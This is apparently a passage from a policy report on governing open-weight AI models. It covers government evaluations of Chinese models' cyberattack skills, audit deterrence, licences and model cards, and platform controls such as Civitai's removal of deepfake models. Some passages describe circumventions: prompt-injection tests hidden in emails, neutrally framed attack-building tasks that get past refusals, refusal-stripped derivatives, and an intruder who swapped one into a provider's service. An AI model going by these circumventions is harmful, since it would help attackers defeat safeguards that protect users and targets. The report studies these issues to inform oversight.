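Government bodies now test many of the leading open-weight models. CAISI downloads the weights and runs them on servers it controls, so a developer can't give it a better-behaved version than everyone else gets.

CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, shows why independent criteria matter. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On a set of tests that CAISI had committed to before seeing the results, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. As with GLM-5.2, the gap barely showed on public mathematics problems. But the model scored 44% on the unpublished PortBench, against 78% for GPT-5.5, and 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles that were only partly private.

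The GLM-5.2 assessment added tests of safeguards and security, for which Z.AI had published no results. CAISI found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. However, none of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI hid in material such as emails took control of the model. CAISI left the model's refusals in place, so the safeguard results show how easily someone can misuse it by prompting alone, not how it performs in the worst case.

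CAISI and UK AISI then tested Kimi K3 together. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts (TechInformed). The safeguards blocked neither kind of task (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, before Moonshot published the weights.

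By December the gap had narrowed. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro against Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with defences such as live antivirus software. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that, on the first network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder network, and neither model completed the hardest. Ten attempts are too few to rank two models this close, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that a successful attack cost about $42 and that Kimi refused none of the tasks.

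| Model | Evaluator | When the result came | Response to attack-building or hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Completed 22 days after the weights | No refusals in ten tasks |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | Before the weights | Safeguards did not block them |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | About five weeks after the weights | No refusals |

### What the government tests changed

There is little sign that these tests changed what developers do. Moonshot published the Kimi K3 weights even though it already had the test results, and its next model was just as willing to help with hacking tasks. Z.AI may be a partial exception. It reported no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, CAISI pointed this out in July, and in August the company published two such scores for GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing the weights. But other developers were also changing their practice after Anthropic restricted Mythos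 Preview, and GLM-5.3 was more dangerous than GLM-5.2, so CAISI's report may not have influenced Z.AI's decisions.

Buyers and legislators have had more obvious uses for the tests. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It warned that the models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Its recommendations include finding out which models organisations are running and sharing information about threats. According to NIST, CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI before purchase, so a developer whose model fails a test could lose a sale.

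CAISI cannot order a developer to fix anything. Its parent body, NIST, may issue testing guidelines but cannot make them binding, as an article in Just Security explains. CAISI's evaluations therefore have very little follow-up, though they have good access, independence from the developer and public reports. CAISI is also not entirely disinterested, since it belongs to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. The public weights provide some protection against bias, because anyone who doubts a result can repeat the test, unless the test is private.

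### Evidence that audits change conduct

The best evidence that audits can change conduct comes from factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 for a new system with several changes:

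- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

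The trial shows that changing auditors' incentives can change the behaviour of the firms they audit, which few studies of auditing have shown. It can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the treated plants got all of them. The setting also helped a great deal, because each chimney had an address and an owner, and the regulator could order a plant to close. No comparable experiment exists for AI developers, and the result applies to them only to the extent that those conditions do.

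### When the threat of an audit deters

A simple model shows which conditions matter. Someone who cares only about money will be deterred from cheating if

audit probability × detection probability × identification probability × penalty > gain from cheating.

Detection means the chance that an audit finds the cheating, and identification means the chance that the forum can then find the person responsible. The probabilities multiply, so if any one is low, the product is low even when the others are high. In Gujarat's old system, auditors reported 7% of plants. If all of those were real offenders, the auditors caught only about 12% of offenders. Even if every plant had been audited and its owner known for certain, the penalty would have had to exceed eight times the gain to deter cheating.

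Two invented examples illustrate very different cases. In the first, a developer might skip a required worst-case test and report a pass. In the second, an anonymous person earns donations by uploading models modified to never refuse requests to a platform that forbids such models.

| | Named developer | Anonymous adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | $3 million | $2,000 |
| Chance of an audit | 50% | 1% |
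| Chance that the audit detects it | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of identifying the person or company | 100% | 2% |
| Penalty | $20 million | $50,000 |
| Expected penalty | $6 million | $9 |

The developer has good reason to run the test, and any penalty above $10 million would be enough to deter it from cheating. The adapter has little reason to comply, even though his cheating is easier to detect than the developer's. Deterring him would take a penalty above $11 million, which he could never pay. Auditing every upload would raise the expected penalty only to $900, which is less than he gains by cheating, so deterrence also requires a better chance of identifying him. With a 10% chance of an audit and a 50% chance of identification, the expected penalty would be $2,250, just above his gain.

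A platform can sometimes punish an account without identifying its owner. That may deter someone who adapts models and has spent years building a following, but someone using a throwaway account has nothing to lose.

A developer can be identifiable and still not be deterred. AISI and CAISI can test every major model Moonshot publishes and know who made it, but they cannot fine the company. If Moonshot expects to lose few customers over a bad result, it faces almost no penalty and almost no deterrent. This is one plausible reason Kimi K3.1 Pro was no more reluctant than its predecessor.

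Han (2026), *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, illustrates the same logic with a simulation in which software agents, some with a reason to lie, reported information for a shared decision. Auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, a larger gain than giving the agents better information. When audits could not distinguish lies from honest reports, punishment made no difference at any of the four levels tested. This follows from how deterrence works in the model and is not evidence about companies. When Han gave real language models the chance to misreport, they were honest in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment could not show whether audits would deter them from lying.

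### Captured auditors

Critics of auditing argue that auditors end up serving the companies they examine, and evidence from other industries supports them. Raji and colleagues cite research in which car owners sought out lenient emissions inspectors, and an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient towards factories they had inspected before. Selling other services to the same client can also corrupt an auditor, as it did when Arthur Andersen both audited and advised the energy company Enron. In AI, the hiring software company Pymetrics helped decide what questions its auditors would ask.

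The obvious remedies are those used in Gujarat: a central fund, random assignment and repeat measurements. Rotating auditors may also help, but the evidence is mixed, because a new auditor knows less about the company. Raji and colleagues also recommend a public board to oversee auditors, like the one the United States created for company accounts after Enron.

Open weights make it unusually easy to repeat a measurement, provided that the first tester used the published version. OpenAI ran its worst-case tests on a near-final version of gpt-oss, so the published model's results could differ slightly. Before publication, testers still depend on the developer for access, and a small organisation may worry that the developer won't invite it back after a harsh report.

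### Audits of one model and thousands of derivatives

An audit covers one version of a model, but other developers may publish thousands of modified versions. A worst-case test partly addresses this problem by having a well-funded tester try hard to make the original model dangerous. If the tester fails, most developers with less money will probably fail too. The test can therefore cover modified versions that don't exist yet, which an ordinary test of the released model cannot.

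That assurance weakens with time because adapters may find cheaper training methods, merge the model with another or connect it to better tools. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change to a model's training, tools or abilities. Once the weights are public, however, an adapter often makes the change and has little reason to pay for a test.

Testing every derivative would be wasteful. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated network costs $46, so ten attempts would cost $460 per model. At that price, testing the 3,471 original uncensored models that 10a Labs found would cost about $1.6 million, and testing all 2.75 million repositories on Hugging Face nearly $1.3 billion. Many derivatives are small and cheaper to run, but people would also have to set up the tests and interpret the results. An auditor could instead test the most downloaded derivatives, a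 random sample of the rest, and any that attract complaints. Raji and colleagues report that complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections, although poorer communities may complain less.

Even a perfect audit would make little difference to some harms. In the pension case, a worst-case test would have shown only that the model could write persuasive letters, as many existing models can. Because the marginal risk would have been small, the model could have legitimately passed the audit and the developer could have published the weights. The customer would still have got the letters.

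## Model cards, use policies and licences

Developers usually publish documents with a model's weights, and these show what they claimed about the model and how they allowed others to use it. A *model card* describes the model, including its training, performance and risks. An *acceptable use policy* lists the uses the developer forbids. A *licence* sets the legal conditions for using, changing and sharing the files.

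Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that model cards, use policies and licences cannot replace one another. A card warning that a model can write convincing scams does not forbid anyone to use the model for scams. A use policy forbidding scams is generally not legally binding unless the developer writes it into the licence or gets users to agree to it.

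### When the documents contradict each other

Many developers use Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. It lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the work if they meet a few conditions, such as passing on the licence text and existing notices. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models under this licence but has a separate usage policy that forbids deception and certain high-risk uses. Neither the licence nor Qwen's model cards mention the policy.

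Suppose a company downloads a Qwen model, keeps the notices and uses the model lawfully for one of the high-risk purposes on Alibaba's list. Alibaba could say that this use broke its policy. The company could reply that it accepted only the licence, which permitted the use, and the company would probably win. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that Apache 2.0 does not expressly rule out use restrictions, but conclude that its broad permission leaves no room for them.

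Meta and DeepSeek avoid this conflict for some models by listing forbidden uses in their own licences. Other conflicts can still arise when one model is built on another. DeepSeek released its distilled models under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0, but the terms of the underlying models also apply. Someone who reads only the MIT licence could miss a restriction in those terms.

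### The documents of 500 popular models

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 models that people had downloaded most from Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found a model card for 498 of them (99.6%), safety-specific fields for 376 (75.2%) and an acceptable use policy for 106 (21.2%). The licences broke down as follows:

| Terms | Models |
|---|---|
| Permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT | 307 |
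| Custom licence that includes a use policy | 89 |
| Google's Gemma terms, with a separate use policy | 17 |
| Other licence | 12 |
| No explicit licence | 75 |

Only 21.2% of the sampled models have a use policy, but the share rises to 40.4% if Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, are counted as having one. The lower figure excludes Alibaba's policy because the Qwen model cards and licences don't refer to it. This figure is more useful, since people are unlikely to follow a policy they have no reason to know about.

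The study also compared each model's downloads with the depth of its documentation, which it measured by counting safety-related words in the model's card. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in these counts (R-squared below 0.01). The developer's identity was a better predictor, since cards from Meta and Google used many of the words and Qwen's used few. All 500 models were popular, so the result doesn't show whether popular models have better cards than the many models that are rarely downloaded.

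### What counting words can show

Some of the words the researchers took from a NIST risk profile are very general. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so a card that mentions a model's multilingual capabilities would count towards both. This may be why those two categories were the most common, with 288 and 256 models. If the 75.2% figure is based on the same words, it is best read as an upper limit on the share of cards with anything useful about safety.

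In an earlier study, *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues measured how often this kind of search goes wrong. They searched popular Hugging Face cards for words about ethics, read a sample of 243 matches and judged 88 (36.2%) irrelevant. "Private", for example, often referred to an unreleased dataset. After dropping the two words that caused the most errors, they read 121 documents without a match, including some from GitHub, and found that the search had missed only two relevant ones.

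The two studies used different word lists, so these error rates may not apply to the 500 models, though the pattern probably does. A card that contains none of the words very likely has nothing on safety, but finding the words is only weak evidence that the card covers it.

Gao and colleagues found that developers usually mentioned risks only briefly in their documentation, gave little practical advice on reducing them and often reused identical passages. Chae and colleagues likewise criticise statements such as "may generate harmful content" that appear without an explanation of what was tested.

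One proposal is a safety card on which a developer would record specific results, such as a 95% refusal rate on direct harmful requests, along with the size of the test and the other models that influenced the model's training. This would give an auditor a claim to check against the published weights, although the developer would still be reporting on itself.

### Whether restrictions survive from parent to derivative

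An adapter who uploads a derivative writes a new card and chooses what to enter as the licence. The parent's restrictions stay visible on the derivative only if the adapter repeats them. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines how often adapters do so, using data on 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories collected in October 2025 and 1,033,781 traced links between parents and derivatives.

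One study used software to detect licences with ethical restrictions on uses such as surveillance or malware. In a check on 200 licence texts, 96% of those the software flagged contained such restrictions, and it flagged 91% of the texts that had them.

The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved about every 1.31 steps, where a step is one adaptation, such as fine-tuning Llama. At that rate, a share that starts at 100% falls to 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

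Xu and colleagues then asked a broader question: does the public evidence establish whether a derivative is restricted at all? They counted the evidence as insufficient if, for example, the derivative or one of its ancestors had no recognisable licence. They started from 1,916 models with restrictions and looked at 133,812 descendants, counting each one once. (The halving rate counts every pairing of an ancestor with a descendant, so the two sets of figures don't match exactly.)

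The evidence was sufficient for 38% of models one step from the original. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. Xu and colleagues call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because it is the first step where the share is 20% or less.

A horizon of seven steps makes the situation sound better than it is. It depends on the choice of a 20% threshold, and a 40% threshold would reduce it to one step. Most derivatives are also only a few steps from an original model. A forum should probably worry more about the direct derivatives, because for 62% of them it could not tell from public evidence whether restrictions applied.

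Software packages seem to keep their licence terms for longer. Xu and colleagues started from packages on PyPI, a repository of Python packages, that were under the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute modified versions to share the source code. On a scale from 0 to 1, average restrictiveness fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth step.

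The researchers attribute the difference to packages declaring their dependencies in a form that other software can read, whereas a model's weights carry no record of its parent's terms. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is loose because it tracks duties to share code rather than bans on harmful uses. The loss at the first step is also about as large as the fitted curve gives for models.

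They also simulated rules that a platform might adopt for models without a recognisable licence. Copying restrictions from an ancestor hardly moved the horizon when applied to half of these models, because many had no ancestor with a licence to copy. Requiring every model to have declared terms, with restrictive terms as the default, worked better, moving the average horizon to about 20 steps when applied to three quarters of these models. However, part of this effect would come from restrictions that no developer had chosen.

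### From models to applications

Restrictions are even less likely to reach the applications that people build with a model. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed models from Hugging Face into software on GitHub and found that licences written specially for machine learning, which often restrict uses, survived in only 4.2% of cases. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications built with it that had a known licence had dropped StarCoder's terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of moves from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

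An application whose licence differs from that of the model it uses does not necessarily breach the model's licence. For example, an application that fetches StarCoder from Hugging Face each time it runs contains no copy of the model, and its developer may have meant to license only the new code. But someone who reads only the application's licence would not learn that StarCoder's licence forbids certain uses.

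Developers neglect even the modest conditions of permissive licences. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), 95.8% of the models labelled with a permissive licence lacked the full licence text. People who adapt a model are supposed to pass that text on, which is harder if the developer never supplied it.

### Whether a developer could enforce a restriction

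To enforce a use restriction in court, a developer needs a legal right, a defendant bound by the terms, evidence of a breach and a reason to sue.

Copyright would be the simplest legal basis for enforcing licence conditions. Copying a protected work without permission is normally an infringement, so the owner can attach conditions to its permission and sue people who ignore them, including people it has never dealt with. But weights are numbers produced by a training program, and Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright probably does not protect them. Chae and colleagues still knew of no settled precedent in 2026. If copyright does not cover the weights, people don't need the developer's permission to copy them, so threatening to withdraw it achieves little.

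Other rights may fill part of the gap. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) suggests that a separate right protecting investment in databases could arguably cover weights. In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court protected a model's architecture and parameters under unfair competition law, but not copyright, according to China IP Law Update's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law*. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had sued a rival over a model that turns faces into cartoons. The ruling could help a developer whose competitor copies its model, but it would be of little use against a fraudster who doesn't compete with the developer.

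A developer can also rely on a contract, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who had to accept Meta's terms before downloading Llama has probably agreed to them, but someone who got a compressed copy from a repackager may never have seen them. Chae and colleagues note that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless users had proper notice of them. Henderson and Lemley add that some US courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright law leaves unprotected.

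A developer can easily find evidence that someone who adapts the model has uploaded an uncensored derivative or left out the licence, because anyone can see these breaches. Fraud committed with a private copy is much harder to discover.

Even a developer with a good case may have little reason to sue, because it would pay for the lawsuit while most of the benefit would go to other people. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its model's terms. The only enforcement they had found was the suspension of some accounts.

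They find this inaction revealing because developers had ideal test cases. People had used open image models such as Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the terms of nearly all such models prohibit. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that offered to make such images, but the suit relied on California business law rather than a developer's licence.

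Henderson and Lemley don't think courts should make terms that restrict how a model is used easier to enforce. Companies also use these terms to stop competitors from training on a model's answers, and the terms can discourage honest research. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses to forbid. California has nevertheless passed a law that requires some developers to use licence terms that oblige licensees to keep a model's ability to label its output.

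Licence restrictions can influence people without a lawsuit. A bank's lawyers will probably read the Llama licence and stop a project that breaks it, because the bank is easy to find and has a lot to lose. A breach also gives the developer grounds to ask a hosting platform to remove a derivative model. But organisations that check licences this carefully are unlikely to be the ones using models for fraud.

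### The open-source objection

The open-source movement objects to use restrictions on principle. The Open Source Initiative holds that people should be free to use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission. Its definition of open-source software also excludes licences that discriminate against a field of activity, so a licence that bans military use does not qualify.

Use policies also face practical objections. Each company writes its own list of forbidden uses, and the lists differ considerably, so someone who merges three models may have to comply with three lists. The GPL forbids extra restrictions on derivatives, so work under it can be hard to combine with a model that has a use policy.

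Supporters of restrictions have developed *responsible AI licences*, which Contractor and colleagues proposed in 2022. These licences allow people to use, change and share a model but prohibit listed harmful uses, and many require anyone who adapts the model to pass the prohibitions on. Stable Diffusion has such a licence. The licences' developers argue that ordinary open-source licences don't suit AI models, partly because those licences can't restrict harmful uses.

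In 2024 a group including Contractor called for standard clauses, to reduce the number of conflicting lists of restrictions, and for restrictions tailored to high-risk fields such as healthcare. Chae and colleagues also want use policies inside licences. They say researchers would know from clear rules what they may do, and that shared norms can influence people even when a lawsuit is impractical.

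Standardising the clauses would still leave open who should write them. Companies mostly write them now, but Tse and colleagues point out that a Chinese national standards committee wants developers and open-source communities to specify prohibited uses together. If restrictions disappear from most derivatives within two steps, as the evidence from Hugging Face suggests, they can't prevent much misuse or hinder many users, which weakens the practical arguments both for and against them. They mainly burden organisations that check the terms of everything they use.

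### The documents in the pension case

In the pension case, the model card would mainly affect the developer. If the card gives a refusal rate for fraudulent requests, investigators can test the original weights and, if they measure a much lower rate, ask the developer to explain the difference.

What the adapter may do depends on the licence. Under Apache 2.0, the adapter may remove the model's refusals and republish it if they keep the required notices. The developer would then have little legal basis to complain, even if a separate policy forbids fraud. If the licence includes the policy and requires adapters to pass it on, an adapter who leaves it out has probably broken the licence. The developer could ask the platform to take the derivative down, but suing a pseudonymous person in another country would still be impractical.

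If whoever adapted the model passed on the ban on fraud, the small company selling access to the derivative had notice of it and would find it harder to justify keeping no logs. If they left the ban out, the company could truthfully say that it had never seen one.

The documents make almost no difference to the customer, because fraud is already a crime and the police can prosecute him without relying on the licence. The pensioners never agreed to the licence and probably couldn't sue under it, but they could cite the use policy as evidence that the developer had foreseen this kind of fraud. That might help their case, but it could also give other developers a reason to write vaguer policies.

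## Controls at hosting platforms and inference providers

Companies that a forum can find usually stand between a developer and the people who use its model. Most people download weights from a few sites. One of them, Hugging Face, has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to Jensen Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). Anyone who wants to use one of the largest models usually has to pay for time on someone else's computers.

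### What each company can see and stop

Hosting platforms handle files, inference providers handle requests, and compute providers rent out computers and let customers decide what to run on them.

| Company | What it can see | What it can do | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting platform | Files, accounts, uploads and downloads | Gate downloads, label or delete files, ban accounts | Copies people already have |
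| Inference provider | Customers, payments, requests and answers | Check identity, keep logs, filter requests, cut customers off | Anyone who runs the model elsewhere |
| Compute provider | Customers, payments and the machines they rent | Check identity, end the rental | People who own their hardware |

Some companies, such as Hugging Face and the image-model sharing site Civitai, both host models and run them for users. Partnership on AI points out that a service that does both can monitor use much as an application developer can.

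To download a gated model, a user must log in and accept conditions, or wait for the uploader's approval. This records who downloaded the file, but not who received a copy afterwards.

### Models of real people on Civitai

The best evidence about moderation concerns image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Most were LoRAs, small add-on files that change what a larger image model draws. Some uploaders reported training with as few as 20 photographs, and training can take about 15 minutes on a home computer with a good graphics card.

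The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two popular image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They found 2,081 that depicted identifiable people, almost 200 of them on Hugging Face and the rest on Civitai. About 96% of the people depicted were women. Not all were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, so they inferred sexual purposes from names, tags and descriptions. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but uploaders had a reason to be discreet. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people without clearly banning models that could produce them, so an uploader could keep to the rules by advertising such a model with a fully clothed picture.

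Civitai could easily have located models of real people, because its own data flags them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) used this flag and found that such models made up about 15% of the site's 221,304 add-ons.

### What the payment companies changed

In April 2025 Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes after pressure from payment companies. It also stopped people from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card processor the next month. From 23 May users could no longer use a card to buy the site's currency or start a membership, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

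Civitai also banned models of real people that May. It cited the payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so the ban can't be attributed to the payment companies alone. But journalists had been reporting on these models since 2023, and Civitai banned them only when its income was at risk.

Wagner and Cetinic found that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models. That number fits the earlier count, since uploaders were adding almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models a month by December 2024. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a competitor, Tensor.Art, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July under pressure from payment companies.

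### Where the deleted models went

Volunteers copied models to Hugging Face during the short period Civitai had given uploaders before the deletions. By July more than 5,000 were there, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The copies had names such as "Test model", and a separate website listed which model each file contained. These names also made it harder for a woman to discover that somebody had made a model of her, because searching Hugging Face for her name would not find it.

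Five thousand is about 10% of the deleted models. The share that survived must be higher, since the volunteers were still uploading and some copies were presumably elsewhere online or on private computers.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) reports a search of eight platforms that found 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that at least one major platform restricts. The total covers models found by the end of May 2026 and counts versions and copies separately. An archive site with no published content rules listed 8,318 of them. Its listings jumped on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first rule change.

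The archive mostly links to files stored elsewhere, so volunteers copying models in bulk would explain the jump at least as well as the migration of uploaders that Wang and colleagues describe. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is weak evidence that the rules failed, because the count includes a lot of material that Civitai still allowed and may miss models the site had already deleted.

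The archive also listed 997 models that people could still get after Civitai had removed them. These made up 12% of the archive's listings. Nobody has measured what share of all the models Civitai removed are still available.

The removals seem to have made models of real people harder to find. Wang and colleagues found 935 across all eight platforms, compared with the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai alone. Much of the difference could come from the search method, since a keyword search would miss a file called "Test model", though an ordinary visitor would miss it too.

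Hugging Face could probably remove many of the copies with little effort, because the archive's Hugging Face links led to 3,820 files uploaded by only 424 accounts. Civitai gives each file a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and an exact copy has the same hash wherever it is stored. Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms share the hashes of models they remove. Hugging Face could then block an exact copy at upload without running the model. Changing a single byte gives the file a new hash, so determined uploaders would get around the block, and the platform would need to compare the weights to catch them.

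Checks at upload can also stop a file before anyone downloads it. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse images, and removing five to ten such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed for photorealistic images of minors. The site did host models of celebrities, which suggests that the company's willingness to act mattered more than its technical ability.

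### Hugging Face's rules on hacking models

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or write malicious code. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised offensive hacking. A month later, the same uploader still had other models there with weakened safeguards, and users only had to accept conditions to access one of them. Other accounts offered models marketed for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

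Removing a model's refusals does not make it a hacking tool. Refusals can also hinder defenders, as when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the blocked requests contained real attack commands, and running GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines also kept stolen credentials from leaving those machines.

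If a platform bans models based on how uploaders advertise them, uploaders can evade the ban by posting the same file under a more neutral name. The ban still keeps the platform from openly promoting attack tools to people who might not otherwise find them.

Hugging Face's rules on models of real people are also unclear. Hawkins and colleagues quote a Hugging Face ban on content published without the consent of the people it represents, and conclude that all the models they found there probably broke it. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade such models. The wording may have changed between the two readings, but uploaders and victims should be able to tell from the policy whether a model is allowed.

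### Attackers on a hosted service

In July 2025 researchers described malware that used an open-weight model during an attack on Ukrainian targets. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues hacking techniques, attributes the malware's use to APT28, a group widely linked to Russian military intelligence. Victims opened email attachments disguised as AI applications. The malware sent requests through Hugging Face's programming interface to a Qwen model, which wrote commands for collecting documents and information about the victim's computer.

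The attackers used about 270 Hugging Face access tokens, according to The Hacker News (2025). A token is a credential tied to an account, so Hugging Face could in principle have linked the requests to accounts, revoked the tokens and kept the records for investigators. The requests also came from infected computers, so their network addresses might have helped identify victims.

Noticing the attack would have been harder. A request for a command that lists a computer's files looks like routine administration, and spreading requests over 270 tokens leaves less of a pattern on each one, so a filter would probably have let them through. Hugging Face would have been most useful once somebody else had found the malware and could tell the company what to search for.

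The AI Incident Database lists both Hugging Face and Alibaba as alleged developers of the system involved. Alibaba had published the weights and presumably saw none of the requests, whereas Hugging Face could be asked when it learned of the attack and which accounts it closed.

Inference providers can also be attacked. In November 2026 an intruder replaced a DeepSeek model at the provider Prime Intellect with a publicly available copy modified to remove its refusals, which served customers for about 53 hours. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that the original refused 98 of 100 harmful requests on one test and the copy refused one, although the two had the same general abilities.

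Customers who relied on the model's refusals had lost that protection without being told. But Prime Intellect could find out when the substitution began and ended, test the substitute and contact every affected customer, which nobody could do for people running private copies.

### Identity checks on large customers

Tse and colleagues argue that once weights are public, identity checks and usage monitoring have to move from the developer to distribution platforms and deployers. Compute providers are also well placed to check identities for the largest models. Renting a server big enough for GLM-5.2 costs thousands of dollars a month, so relatively few customers do it. Checking who these customers are would add little to the bill and would not require the provider to read anything they wrote. If investigators later traced an attack to the server, the provider could tell them who had rented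 it.

This case rests on reasoning about hardware and prices rather than measured results, and it depends heavily on the threshold for checking customers. Suppose compute providers had to check anyone renting eight H200 chips. A customer could avoid the check by compressing GLM-5.2 to four bits per parameter so that it fits on three. Lowering the threshold to three chips would cover this customer, but also many university laboratories and small companies.

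Any threshold on rented computers would miss someone who buys access by the token, as the pension fraudster could for under $50. Checks therefore have to cover inference providers too, and they have to include small customers if the aim is to deter fraud. A spending threshold makes more sense for attacks that take a lot of computing, such as repeated attempts to break into a network.

Criminals can also use somebody else's account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen AI credentials, and victims left with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In those cases, even a perfect identity check would identify the victim. A provider might still notice a sudden jump in usage, such as a small design firm using a hundred times its usual amount of computing.

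### Privacy, cost and displacement

The privacy objection is strongest against logs, because a provider that stores every request has data worth stealing. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in requests to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter disconnected three providers.

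Some companies now offer private inference, in which requests travel encrypted to a protected machine and the provider's staff can't read them. The hardware certifies which program is running, so if a provider put a filter inside the protected machine, customers or auditors could confirm that it was there. Investigators would lose the logs, but identity checks would still work because the provider has to know whom to bill.

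Identity checks cost more, relative to the bill, for a student spending $5 than for a company spending $50,000. Small providers also have fewer customers to share the cost of a verification system. A sensible compromise would accept an ordinary card payment for light use and require proof of identity above a spending limit. This would spare the student an identity check, but a fraudster with a $50 budget would avoid it too.

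The objection to these controls with the most evidence is that they displace models and users to other platforms. Models that Civitai deleted reappeared elsewhere, and a customer rejected by providers in one country can try a provider in another. Removal still has some effect, because each move delays some users and others do not follow. But the most committed users are the most likely to follow, and they may end up on platforms with no moderation. Platforms could reduce displacement by acting together, since a shared list of hashes is useful only if the next platform checks it.

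### Private judges

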